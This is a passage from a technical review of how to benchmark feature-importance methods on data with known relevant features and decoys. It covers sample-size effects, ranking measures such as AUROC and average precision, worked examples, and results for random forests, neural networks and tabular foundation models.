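Lee and colleagues used three synthetic tables, each with 10,000 rows and 20 independent features with values between 0 and 1. The features' coefficients were in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and a row's label was 1 if its weighted sum exceeded a threshold. The threshold differed between tables, so that 25%, 51% or 75% of the labels were positive. At each step, they trained forests on 100 bootstrap samples, averaged the MDI scores, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the full table.

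They reduced the number of rows by repeatedly halving the sample, adding an intermediate size wherever accuracy fell sharply. They removed features starting with the most important. They measured accuracy by the classification AUC, the probability that the model gives a random positive row a higher score than a random negative one.

Cutting rows changed the feature ranking slowly while the classification AUC stayed above roughly 0.8, and rapidly once the AUC fell below that. With fewer features, the ranking stayed about as stable at an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7 as at higher values. In one comparison, a model with all 20 features but only ten rows had an AUC of 0.68, and its importance scores showed no clear order. A model with all the rows but only ten features had a lower AUC, 0.62, yet its scores remained clearly separated.

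Chance correlations explain the contrast. Removing an independent feature turns its contribution into noise. The ten weakest features account for only 13% of the variance of the weighted sum, and the forest still has 10,000 rows to average out the noise. The correlations of neighboring features with the sum differ by about 0.02, while the standard error of each correlation is 0.01 with 10,000 rows and 0.33 with ten. All 20 features in these tables were relevant, so the experiment tested whether forests can order relevant features, not whether they can reject decoys.

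In the six medical data sets, the rankings moved further from the original as accuracy fell, whether Lee and colleagues reduced accuracy by cutting features or by cutting rows. Cutting features disturbed the ranking less than cutting rows in three data sets and more in the other three. Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Cutting features disturbed the ranking less in the data on heart abnormalities and more in the data on inflammatory bowel disease.

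Correlated features are a likely reason for the exceptions. If two features overlap, removing one can raise the importance of the other, so the original ranking is no longer the right standard. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on five of the data sets after removing the weaker feature of each highly correlated pair, using progressively stricter limits on correlation. In 16 of 20 analyses, stricter limits shifted the result in favor of cutting features.

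On real data, the study used a ranking computed from at most 1,569 rows as its reference, and nobody knows whether that ranking was correct. The comparison therefore measured stability rather than accuracy. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that a stable importance result can still be an answer to the wrong question about relevance.

### The probability argument

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why losing rows does more harm. They assume yes-or-no features whose coefficients add up to 1. To learn that feature $j$ matters more than feature $i$, a model needs at least one row with $i$ but not $j$ and one with $j$ but not $i$. In both rows, the other features must bring the sum close enough to the threshold that adding $j$ would push it over but adding $i$ would not.

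They take the share of rows close enough to the threshold to be roughly the gap between the two coefficients, $\delta$. A quarter of these have only $i$ present and another quarter have only $j$. If the population is much larger than the training set, their formula for the probability that $k$ training rows include both kinds simplifies to

$$p=1-2\left(1-\frac{\delta}{4}\right)^k+\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^k$$

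With 20 features and coefficients in the same proportions as before, the gap is 0.09 between the strongest and weakest features and 0.005 between neighbors.

| Training rows | Strongest against weakest | Neighboring features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 81% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 48% |

A small sample can thus separate strong features from weak ones without settling the order of features with similar importance. The exact percentages are less reliable because they take the share of useful rows to be $\delta$, which assumes that the weighted sum is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sum clusters around 0.5, so when the threshold is 0.5, the share of useful rows is about $3\delta$.

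The formula does not include the number of features available to the model, and Lee and colleagues take this as a reason why cutting features does little harm. This inference is weak because the formula assumes that the other features' contributions to each row are known, and the contributions of removed columns are not. The argument about noise and sample size explains their simulation better.

The study later appeared in IEEE Access. In *New article published on IEEE Access*, SysBioBig, the Padova research group involved in the work, says that cutting features preserves the validity of importance scores "to a much greater extent" than cutting rows. This is a weaker claim than saying that cutting features does no harm.

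*Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) also supports the finding about rows. It reports random forest importance over 100 random splits of three educational data sets, each using 80% of the rows for training. The standard deviation of a top-ten feature's score was less than 12% of its mean on OULAD, a large data set, 8% to 20% on a smaller one, and 18% to 41% on another. Any two of these training sets share about 80% of their rows, so scores from independent samples would probably vary more.

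### Sample size and signal strength in Local MDI+

The number of rows needed depends on how strong the signal is. If five equally strong, independent features together explain 80% of the outcome's variance, each has a correlation of 0.4 with it. If they explain 10%, each correlation is only 0.14, and the strongest of 50 decoys typically reaches at least that with 300 rows. For a method based on simple correlations, this drop in signal is about as harmful as losing seven eighths of the rows.

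In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) varied both settings. Their method extends MDI+ from whole data sets to single predictions. It scores a feature by how much its terms in the regularized regression contribute to the prediction for a given row.

The tests used six real regression tables from OpenML with between 15 and 81 features. Liang and colleagues chose relevant features at random and simulated outcomes from three rules: a sum of five features, a sum plus products of feature pairs, and a sum plus terms for whether both features in a pair were positive. The rules explained 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the variance, and the samples had 300, 500 or 1,000 rows. They computed a recovery AUROC for each evaluation row, averaged the results, and repeated each setting 30 times.

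The paper plots these AUROCs but doesn't list their values by sample size. Across sample sizes from 300 to 1,000 rows, Local MDI+ separated relevant from irrelevant features better than three other local methods (LIME, the tree version of SHAP, and a local version of MDI) under the sum rule and the "both positive" rule. Under the rule with products, it was competitive overall and ahead when the signal was weak.

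Local scores are harder to get right than global ones when there are few training rows. In a linear rule, a relevant feature contributes almost nothing to the prediction for a row where its value is close to average, so small errors in the model can rank it below an irrelevant feature. The AUROCs from this study are therefore not directly comparable with those for global rankings.

Liang and colleagues also used 67% of the data for training and 33% for evaluation, so a sample of 300 presumably left about 200 training rows. This matters when comparing their sample sizes with those of a test that counts only training rows.

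### A weak model or a poor importance method

A low recovery AUROC after training on few rows is ambiguous. The model may have learned so little that even a perfect description of it would reveal little about the rule, or it may have learned the rule well and the importance method described it inaccurately.

The model's accuracy at each training size can help explain a poor ranking. If the best possible model explains 80% of the variance but the trained model explains only 2%, the trained model has learned little for any method to find. If the trained model explains 75% and the ranking is still poor, the method is a more likely cause, although a model can also be accurate because it relies on proxies for the relevant features.

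Applying several methods to the same trained model gives stronger evidence. If one ranks the features well and the others don't, the model must contain the necessary information, and the others failed to extract it. If all rank the features badly, the model is the more likely cause, unless the methods share a weakness.

This comparison requires methods that are applied to the same model. LOCO trains additional models, and Local MDI+ fits a regression to each tree, so either could do better because its extra models learned more. Liang and colleagues added the parts of Local MDI+ one at a time and compared each version with the same three rival methods on real data. They measured how well a model could predict from the top 10% of features and how consistent that top 10% remained when they retrained the forest. The table gives the average rank among the four methods, where 1 is best.

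| Version | Prediction | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added parts | 2.50 | 3.08 |
| Also uses rows left out of each tree's sample | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| Also uses the raw features | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Also uses regularized regression (full method) | 1.25 | 1.17 |

Adding the raw features, which changes the model being explained, produced most of the gain in consistency but none of the gain in prediction. These results suggest that better models account for part of the method's advantage, though they do not measure how well the method recovers known features.

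Results can also depend on the software. Burk and colleagues ran several implementations of the same methods and found that the package sage gave a different pattern of marginal SAGE scores from the others. A tester should therefore use the same implementation at every training size.

The tester can also apply one method to several models trained on the same rows. If a different model gives a better ranking, the first model was at least part of the problem. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across models that predict how goods are shipped, training each model with 20 random seeds. For two tree ensembles, two runs of the same model shared more than four of their top five features on average. For a neural network, two runs shared fewer than three. The most important features also differed substantially between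 models whose test accuracies were within four percentage points of one another.

Sample size affects some models more than others. *Computational Resource Optimisation in Feature Selection under Class Imbalance Conditions* compared importance scores on subsamples of five real data sets with rare outcomes, and found that the scores varied least for LightGBM, a library for ensembles of trees. Neither study used data with known relevant features, so they could show disagreement but not which model's ranking was closer to the truth. When the rule is known, the tester can eliminate model error by applying the importance method to the rule itself, as Raskutti and colleagues did in their simulations.

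To check for estimation error, the tester keeps the trained model fixed and adds evaluation rows. If the ranking improves, the earlier estimates were too noisy. This check does not work for ordinary MDI, which uses only the training rows.

Some methods need few evaluation rows. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared SHAP rankings computed from 50, 100 and 300 rows with a reference ranking computed from up to 600, and found them stable even at the small sizes. One likely reason is that SHAP scores do not use the true outcomes, so noise in the evaluation outcomes cannot affect them. *AICO* (2025), which introduces a significance test for features, varied the evaluation set from 100,000 rows down to 100 and reports reliable results even for small sets. The test detected one simulated feature in all ten experiments at every size.

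*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares the variation from SHAP's sampling with the variation from retraining the model, using 435 pairs of features. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by sampling, and fills in unknown features from a set of background rows. With 50 background rows, sampling noise made the order of 11% of the pairs unstable. With 200, the share fell to 4%, but the calculation took four times as much computing. Across 20 retrained neural networks, the order of 87% of the pairs was unstable. More precise SHAP estimates would have removed little of that variation, and much of it may not be an error in SHAP, because networks trained from different starting values can rely on different features.

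## Scoring the ranking

Once every column has an importance score, the tester compares the scores with the record of which columns are relevant and which are decoys. Different measures for this comparison sometimes rank the methods differently, so the tester should choose which to use before seeing the results.

### One ranking worked by hand

Suppose a table has twelve columns. Features E, F, G and H are relevant, and the other eight are decoys. An importance method produces the following scores (the numbers are invented).

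| Place | Column | True share of importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | E | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | decoy | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | G | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 5 | decoy | 0 | 0.07 |
| 6 | decoy | 0 | 0.06 |
| 7 | H | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 8–12 | decoys | 0 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0, −0.02 |

Seven common measures give these results.

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery AUROC | How often does a relevant feature outscore a decoy? | 0.875 |
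| Average precision | How free of decoys is the list down to each relevant feature? | 0.83 |
| Recall at 4 | What share of the relevant features is in the top four? | 0.75 |
| F1 at the known number | How well do the top four match the four relevant features? | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation | Are the relevant features in the right order? | 0.80 |
| Error in relative size | How far are the shares of importance from the true shares? | 0.069 |
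| Share given to decoys | How much of the total importance goes to decoys? | 31% |

With $R$ relevant features, $D$ decoys and scores $s$, the recovery AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{RD}\sum_{r}\sum_{d}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_r>s_d]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_r=s_d]\Big)$$

where $r$ runs over the relevant features and $d$ over the decoys. F and E each outscore all eight decoys, G outscores seven and H outscores five. That makes 28 of 32 pairs, or 0.875.

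Average precision takes the place $p_r$ of each relevant feature and computes the share of columns down to that place that are relevant:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac1R\sum_{r}\frac{\text{number of relevant features in the top } p_r}{p_r}$$

The relevant features stand at places 1, 2, 4 and 7, so the result is $(1/1+2/2+3/4+4/7)/4$, or about 0.83.

If $h$ of the $R$ relevant features are in the top $k$, recall at $k$ is $h/R$ and precision at $k$ is $h/k$. F1 combines the two as $2h/(k+R)$. When $k=R$, all three are equal, and here they are 3/4.

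AUROC gives every misplaced pair the same weight, while average precision gives more weight to mistakes near the top. Moving G up one place, past the decoy above it, raises AUROC by 0.031 and average precision by 0.063. Moving H up one place raises AUROC by the same amount but average precision by only 0.024. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that this extra weight is not desirable in general. The extra weight makes sense for a biologist who can test only the first few genes on a list.

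### How the number of decoys changes the scores

Suppose the tester adds 792 decoys and they all rank below H. The method now ranks the relevant feature above the decoy in 3,196 of 3,200 pairs, so AUROC rises to 0.999. Average precision and recall at 4 don't change, because the first seven places are the same.

The added decoys could also spread through the list in the same pattern as the first eight, with 100 decoys wherever there was one. AUROC would then stay the same, although G would fall to 103rd place and H to 304th.

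| Measure | 8 decoys | 800, new ones all below H | 800, same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.999 | 0.875 |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Recall at 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

AUROC values from tests with different numbers of decoys are therefore not comparable. Lists with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.875 can be the same at the top, and two lists that both have an AUROC of 0.875 can be very different.

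A different problem with average precision and recall is that their chance levels depend on the number of decoys. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, however many decoys there are. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, gives the average precision of a random ranking as the share of positives. With four relevant features, that share is 0.33 for eight decoys and 0.005 for 800, but the exact averages for so few features are higher, at 0.46 and 0.013. An average precision of 0.83 is a modest result with eight decoys and an excellent one with 800. AUROC and average precision can also differ widely when positives are rare, as in the guide's example of a simulated classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

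### Order and relative size

The Spearman correlation compares each feature's true rank with its estimated rank. For $m$ features without ties, it is

$$\rho_S=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$. Among the four relevant features, the method swapped E and F and ordered the rest correctly, so the correlation is 0.8.

The tester should usually leave the decoys out of this calculation. Suppose two methods both rank the relevant features above all eight decoys, one in the right order and the other in exactly the reverse order. Their correlations are 1 and −1 on the relevant features alone, but 0.84 and 0.76 with the decoys included, because most of the correlation then comes from separating relevant features from decoys, which AUROC already measures. Even the method with the right order scores below 1, since the decoys are tied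 in the answer key but not in its scores. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen leave out the independent null features for this reason, but they keep proxies, even those whose true importance is zero.

Including irrelevant features in the correlation can make good results look mediocre. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) introduced a gradient-based method for explaining single predictions and computed correlations over all 20 features of a linear task, 15 of which were noise. If the noise features receive distinct scores, the highest possible correlation is about 0.76, so the method's average of 0.71 was close to the maximum.

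To measure errors in size, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divide each set of importances by the sum of its absolute values and take the root-mean-square difference over all $p$ features:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1p\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\hat\phi_j}{\sum_k|\hat\phi_k|}-\frac{\psi_j}{\sum_k|\psi_k|}\right)^2}$$

Here $\hat\phi_j$ is the estimated importance and $\psi_j$ is the true importance. The division removes differences in scale between methods. In the worked ranking, the RMSE is 0.069, and the largest error is for E, whose share is 0.25 instead of 0.40.

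The RMSE also depends on the number of decoys. If the 792 added decoys all score zero, it falls from 0.069 to 0.008, because the same errors are averaged over 804 columns instead of 12. *A Novel Evaluation Methodology for Supervised Feature Ranking Algorithms* (Overschie, 2021) proposes $R^2$ instead, which divides the squared errors by the variation among the true importances. $R^2$ changes less here, rising from 0.74 to 0.81. Overschie's software, fseval, runs such comparisons on synthetic and real tables.

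fseval also offers log loss, which treats each score as the probability that the feature is relevant. This fits importance scores poorly. If the scores add up to 1, four equally relevant features can receive only 0.25 each, so even a perfect set of scores incurs a loss.

The share given to decoys is the sum of their absolute scores divided by the sum of all absolute scores, which is 0.31 in the example. This share can show differences between methods that the ranking does not. On one of Katakam's nonlinear tasks, SHAP and the new method had almost the same precision among the top features (0.515 and 0.514), but SHAP gave 41% of the importance to irrelevant features and the new method gave 24%. If all 20 features had scored equally, the irrelevant ones would have received 75%.

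But many small scores can add up. If each of the 792 added decoys scored 0.001, the decoys' share would rise from 31% to 61%, even though none of the new ones would outrank a relevant feature.

### Ties, negative scores and undefined results

Suppose a lasso gives positive scores to E and F and exactly zero to the other ten columns. AUROC counts each tie as one half and comes to 0.75. Recall at 4 ranges from 0.5 to 1, depending on which two of the ten tied columns the software lists first. One can average recall over all possible orders of the tied columns, which gives 0.6, or fix a tie-breaking rule before seeing the scores, as *MCIR* (2026) does for its rankings.

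Ties in the answer key also affect rank correlation. In the four-role table, the two members of the redundant pair have the same true importance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy. An estimate that separates the pair slightly and orders everything else correctly then has a Spearman correlation of 0.95, not 1. Kendall's tau has one version, tau-a, that divides by the number of all pairs and another, tau-b, that adjusts for ties. *MCIR* points out that the share of pairs in the wrong order equals $(1-\tau_a)/2$ in a ranking without ties, and that tau-b can't replace tau-a in this formula when there are ties.

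LOCO and permutation importance scores are negative when the model predicts the evaluation rows better without the feature or with its values shuffled. The tester should keep the minus sign for these methods, because taking absolute values would move a decoy with a score of −0.20 from last place to third in the worked ranking. The signs of regression coefficients and local SHAP values instead show the direction of an effect, so a ranking by importance has to use the absolute values of these scores.

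Setting negative scores to zero can also distort the ranking, because a relevant feature with a score of zero would then tie with decoys it had beaten. Some methods discard negative values earlier, while computing the score. *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (2026), which describes such a method for random forests, found that the discarded negative part was the least reproducible component of the scores.

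Some measures can be undefined. Rank correlation, for example, requires at least two features and some variation in both lists. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen could not compute it for the elastic net's LOCO scores in 288 of 600 runs on the interaction-only response, probably because the model had found no signal and all its scores were zero. Their averages use only the remaining runs. Dropping failed runs can make a method look better than it is, so the tester should report how many were dropped.

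### Knowing how many features are relevant

Computing F1 at the known number of relevant features uses information that a real user lacks. In the example, the tester knows that four features are relevant, so they examine the top four. A user who guessed two would have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.5, and one who guessed eight would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. F1 would be 0.67 in both cases, down from 0.75. The score therefore measures how well a method ranks features, but not how well it decides where the relevant ones end, which Boruta and similar methods try to do.

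The chance level also depends on which type of importance is the target. In Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's table of ten features, three have structural importance and four have marginal importance, so random guessing gives average F1 scores of 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. They count a feature as relevant if its true importance is positive, however small.

*SelectArena* scores methods by precision at several fixed values of $k$ on real tables with added noise features, and counts every original feature as relevant. This can penalize methods designed to remove redundant features, which are common in real tables. It may be why MarkovBlanket, one such method, scored below random selection.

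### A comparison that AUROC could not settle

An analyst who has trained several models on the same task can either average their importance scores or average their predictions and explain the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two strategies.

Their theory favors explaining the combined model for LOCO and SAGE. Averaging predictions makes the model itself more accurate, while averaging importance scores leaves the errors of the individual models in place. For LOCO with squared error, they derive that the part of the importance error due to the models shrinks by a factor of

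$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}$$

where $B$ is the number of models and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls to 55% of its size under the other strategy.

The test used three synthetic rules, including the Friedman function, with 20 features, 512 rows and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The reference importances came from 100,000 rows. Over 100 repetitions with neural networks, explaining the combined model gave a lower squared error in the LOCO scores and a higher AUROC on all three rules.

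In a repeat of the test with the foundation model TabICL, both strategies had near-perfect AUROC, but the combined model still had clearly lower squared error. AUROC alone would have shown little difference because both strategies already ranked almost every relevant feature above the irrelevant ones, although the sizes of the scores could still improve.

The squared error used by Paillard and colleagues can also change while the ranking stays the same, as when every importance score is doubled. Better predictions don't guarantee a better result on either measure. In their results for permutation importance, the combined model predicted much more accurately, but the squared error and AUROC of the importance scores barely improved. Permutation importance uses the same model before and after shuffling, so much of the model's error cancels out.

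Paillard and colleagues also used permuted columns in a test on real data. The table held the activity of 50 genes in 572 breast cancer patients, and the task was to predict the cancer subtype. Earlier research had shown that ten of the genes drive the differences between subtypes, and the researchers shuffled the other 40 across patients. They plotted the share of the ten driver genes among the top $k$ for a range of $k$, so they didn't have to choose one value. Explaining the combined model found the driver genes sooner, especially at small $k$. The task was an easy version because the table contained no proxies.

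### Repetition and paired comparisons

Each repetition needs a new training seed as well as new rows and new decoys. *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* found that the Spearman correlation between its feature rankings was 0.62 after a change of seed and 0.61 after a change of data. Much of the instability would therefore have remained with the data fixed.

Methods should be compared on the same draws, because a difficult draw tends to lower every method's score. Suppose the AUROCs of two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.08 over 30 repetitions, and one method is better by 0.02 on average. If each method had its own draws, the standard error of the difference would be 0.021, about as large as the difference. If both used the same draws and their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would be 0.0065, about a third of the difference.

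The error bars in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's main charts show how much average results differ between scenarios, such as those with 200 and 1,000 rows, rather than sampling error. The bars can overlap widely even if one method does best in every scenario. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran 50 repetitions in each scenario, but more repetitions would not shrink the bars much because the scenarios differ in difficulty.

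Overschie recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods across many data sets, and the Friedman test for comparing more than two. Both tests use ranks and do not assume that scores are normally distributed.

### Tests of stability and top-k methods

*SelectArena* measures stability separately from precision by selecting features on 25 bootstrap samples and checking how much the selections overlap. The measure is corrected for chance, so random selection scores about 0 and identical selections score 1, even if they contain only decoys.

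Weighting errors can also make a stability score misleading. Overschie suggests weighting the variance of each feature's score by the inverse of its true importance, to make instability in relevant features count more. This does the opposite, because the inverse is largest for the least important features, and it is undefined for decoys, whose true importance is zero.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether a ranking could be due to the random sampling used to compute the scores. Their procedure checks whether the top feature scores significantly higher than every feature ranked below it, then repeats the check for the second feature and so on until a check fails. A second procedure tests whether the top $k$ features are the right set, ignoring their order. Both procedures assume that the scores are independent, unbiased and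 approximately normal.

The researchers ran the tests on SHAP explanations of individual predictions. On a credit data set, they could not verify even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the predictions at the 5% level. More sampling can help, but halving the gap between two scores roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to separate them.

These tests keep the trained model fixed, so they can show that SHAP would rank the same feature first if it ran again, but not that the feature is relevant in the data-generating process. If a model relies heavily on a decoy, the decoy's first place may be highly significant.

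RAMPART, a method by Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, tries to improve the top of the ranking instead of testing it. It works in rounds:

1. Draw many small random subsets of the rows and features, called minipatches.
2. Train a model on each minipatch and rank its features with any importance method.
3. Average each feature's rank over the minipatches that contain it.
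4. Keep the better half of the features and repeat, until few more than $k$ remain.

This devotes most of the computation to features that may belong in the top $k$. Chen and colleagues prove that RAMPART finds the correct order with high probability under certain assumptions, including that no two of the top features are equally important. A redundant pair like the one in the four-role table violates that assumption. The number of minipatches in the proof grows with $M^3/m$, where $M$ is the number of features and $m$ the number in each minipatch. For 500 features and minipatches of ten, $M^3/m$ is 12.5 million, before constants and a logarithmic factor. The simulations used roughly 10,000 minipatches.

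In those simulations, ten of the features were relevant, and RAMPART ranked them more accurately than SHAP, permutation importance and the standard score for each model. Every method used the same 100 random seeds. The measure was rank-biased overlap, which compares the top 1, top 2 and so on up to the top $k$ with the true lists:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-q)\sum_{s=1}^{k}q^{s-1}\,\frac{\text{overlap of the two top-}s\text{ lists}}{s}$$

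With $q=0.7$, as in the study, the first place carries the most weight. The worked ranking scores 0.39 at $k=4$, and the highest possible score is 0.76 because the sum stops at $k$. Putting E and F in the right order would raise the score to 0.69 but would not change AUROC, average precision or recall at 4.

RAMPART's small minipatches also make its early rounds measure something closer to marginal than to conditional importance. Each first-round minipatch contains ten of the 500 features, so only about 2% of the minipatches that include a proxy also include its signal. In the rest, the proxy may be the best available substitute for the signal and can earn a high rank.

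## What these tests have found

Researchers have published many tests of feature-importance methods on data with known relevant features, but few used permuted decoys. Most used columns of independent random noise instead, and some added features correlated with the relevant ones.

When every column has the same distribution, independent noise is equivalent to separately shuffled copies, so most of these results also apply to permuted decoys. The best-known result about random forests is the exception, because the columns in that test differ in type.

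### Random forests and features with many values

Li and colleagues, who introduced the debiased version of MDI in 2019, simulated 1,000 rows with 50 independent discrete features. Each feature had more categories than the one before, and the relevant features were among those with few categories. Ordinary MDI tended to rank irrelevant features with many categories above the relevant ones.

Part of the reason is that a column with more values offers more possible splits, so one is more likely to reduce the variance by chance. The rest comes from how MDI adds up credit. When a tree splits a group of $n_t$ rows at an arbitrary threshold on a column of pure noise, the split removes on average $1/(n_t-1)$ of the group's variance by chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 rows and 11% for ten. MDI then multiplies the drop by the group's share of all $n$ rows. These two effects of group size cancel, so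 every split on noise gets about the same credit, $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome.

A useless column's importance score depends mainly on how many splits use it. A yes-or-no column can be used only once on any path through a tree, because all the rows in each branch below that split have the same value in that column, while a column with 50 values can be used many times.

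This fault is now mostly of historical interest, because researchers can instead use debiased MDI, the shuffled-copy correction of Nembrini and colleagues, MDI+ or Local MDI+. Ordinary MDI is still used as a baseline, including in some of the newer tests below. Those tests used continuous columns, so differences in the number of categories can't explain MDI's results.

### Neural networks trained on a single table

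Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, compared 20 methods on five synthetic classification tasks. A journal version followed in 2024. Each table had 1,000 rows, and in four of the five tasks every feature was uniform between 0 and 1:

- In the ring task, a row is positive if its first two features place it inside a ring around the center of the square.
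- In the XOR task, a row is positive if exactly one of two features is above 0.5.
- The third task combines a ring and an XOR on separate pairs of features.
- The fourth adds a noisy sum of two further features, which makes six relevant features in all.

The remaining columns were independent uniform decoys, equivalent to shuffled copies. The researchers kept doubling the total number of features until it reached 2,048, and recorded the share of the $p$ relevant features ranked in the top $p$ and the top $2p$. The fifth task used correlated normal features and had either 7 or 81 relevant features, depending on the definition of relevance.

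Some of the methods were saliency methods, which use the slope of a trained network's output with respect to each input. Others built feature selection into the network, for example with a layer of adjustable gates. Most of the network-based methods failed even on these simple tasks once decoys diluted the relevant features. Random forest scores were more reliable on average. The three best methods were TreeSHAP (the version of SHAP for trees), LassoNet (a network with a lasso-like penalty on its inputs), and mRMR (which picks features that share much information with the outcome and little with one another).

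The average doesn't show how results differ between tasks. In the XOR task, neither relevant feature alone gives any information about the label. mRMR starts from single-feature scores, so it should do no better than guessing on this task, and its good overall result must come from the others.

The study also can't fully separate the performance of the importance methods from that of the models. The standard network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. With 2,048 inputs, its first layer has 32,768 weights, but only about 670 rows remained to fit them after setting data aside for cross-validation and early stopping. A network with so many weights and so few rows may never learn the rule. TreeSHAP and the forest scores are computed from tree models, which may have learned more.

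### Explanations of a pretrained network

Tabular foundation models let researchers test explanations of a network that doesn't have to learn from scratch on a few hundred rows. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) compared several explanation methods for one such model, TabICLv2, with their own predictor, TICL³, which uses TabICLv2 to build a linear rule for each row. TICL³ first fits one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole table. For a new row, it finds up to 400 training rows that TabICLv2 represents similarly and fits a linear correction to them. The combined coefficients both make the prediction and serve as its explanation.

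The relevant features in this test differ from row to row. The first three tasks have 11 independent normal features and 1,800 training rows, and the sign of the eleventh feature determines which of two rules generates the label. In the first task, the log-odds of a positive label are $x_1x_2$ when $x_{11}$ is negative and $x_3^2+x_4^2+x_5^2+x_6^2-4$ otherwise. The fourth task has 900 training rows in two groups, with two relevant features for each group and 46 columns of independent noise. Eisenberg and colleagues used no permuted decoys and did not vary the training size.

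Each method could select as many features as the answer key contained for that row. The table gives the average F1 score. The last line is the score expected from random selection, which follows from the number of features in each task.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICL³ | 0.512 | 0.540 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| MAPLE | 0.408 | 0.480 | 0.455 | 0.624 |
| KernelSHAP on TabICLv2 | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.689 | 0.556 |
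| Integrated gradients on TabICLv2 | 0.533 | 0.624 | 0.687 | 0.765 |
| LIME on TabICLv2 | 0.517 | 0.640 | 0.713 | 0.964 |
| Random selection | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.455 | 0.040 |

MAPLE fits local linear rules using a random forest, and LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for random variations of a row. Eisenberg and colleagues emphasize that TICL³ beats MAPLE by 4.7 points on average. But MAPLE did no better than chance on the third task, and all the separate explanation methods applied to TabICLv2 scored higher than TICL³ on every task. The researchers treat those methods as a reference, not as direct competitors, because the importance scores they produce don't determine any prediction.

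The modest scores on the first three tasks are partly due to the answer key, which always counts $x_{11}$ as relevant. A small change in $x_{11}$ makes no difference to a row well inside one of the two regions, so a method that describes local effects correctly may leave it out and score lower. The fourth task has a related problem, since all four informative features help identify a row's group, but the key lists only two of them as relevant.

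In this test, integrated gradients, one of the saliency methods that Passemiers and colleagues tested on small networks, found about three quarters of the relevant features among 50 columns. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the result suggests that the weak networks, not only the saliency methods, caused the earlier failures.

### Foundation models against boosted trees

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared models instead of importance methods. They applied the same three methods (single-feature models, LOCO and conditional SAGE) to two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, and to three boosted-tree libraries, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Boosted trees are built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The elastic net was a linear baseline.

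The design covered every combination of 200 or 1,000 training rows, 10 or 50 features, within-pair correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and the four responses, for a total of 48 scenarios. Each scenario was repeated 50 times, with 2,000 new evaluation rows each time. Independent normal noise made up 60% of the columns, and proxies made up another 10%. All features were normal with the same variance, so the noise columns were equivalent to separately shuffled copies.

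The table shows the average results for the nonlinear response. For boosted trees, it gives the range from the worst to the best of the three libraries.

| Target and measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, F1 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774–0.845 | 0.549 |
| Marginal, rank correlation | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.809–0.868 | −0.028 |
| Conditional, F1 | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.903–0.908 | 0.517 |
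| Conditional, rank correlation | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.743–0.779 | 0.210 |
| Shapley, F1 | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.896–0.906 | 0.485 |
| Shapley, rank correlation | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788–0.816 | −0.039 |

The foundation models did clearly better on marginal importance. On conditional importance, they ranked the features better but were no better at finding the right set. There was little difference on Shapley importance, though those results cover only the tables with ten features because SAGE was too slow for tables with 50.

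The foundation models' lead over boosted trees in marginal importance is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers chose the boosted trees' settings once per table, using all the features, and reused them for the models trained on a single feature. The foundation models have no such settings to reuse. The settings included the number of trees, which could be anywhere from 50 to 1,000, and hundreds of trees fitted to one column can easily memorize noise.

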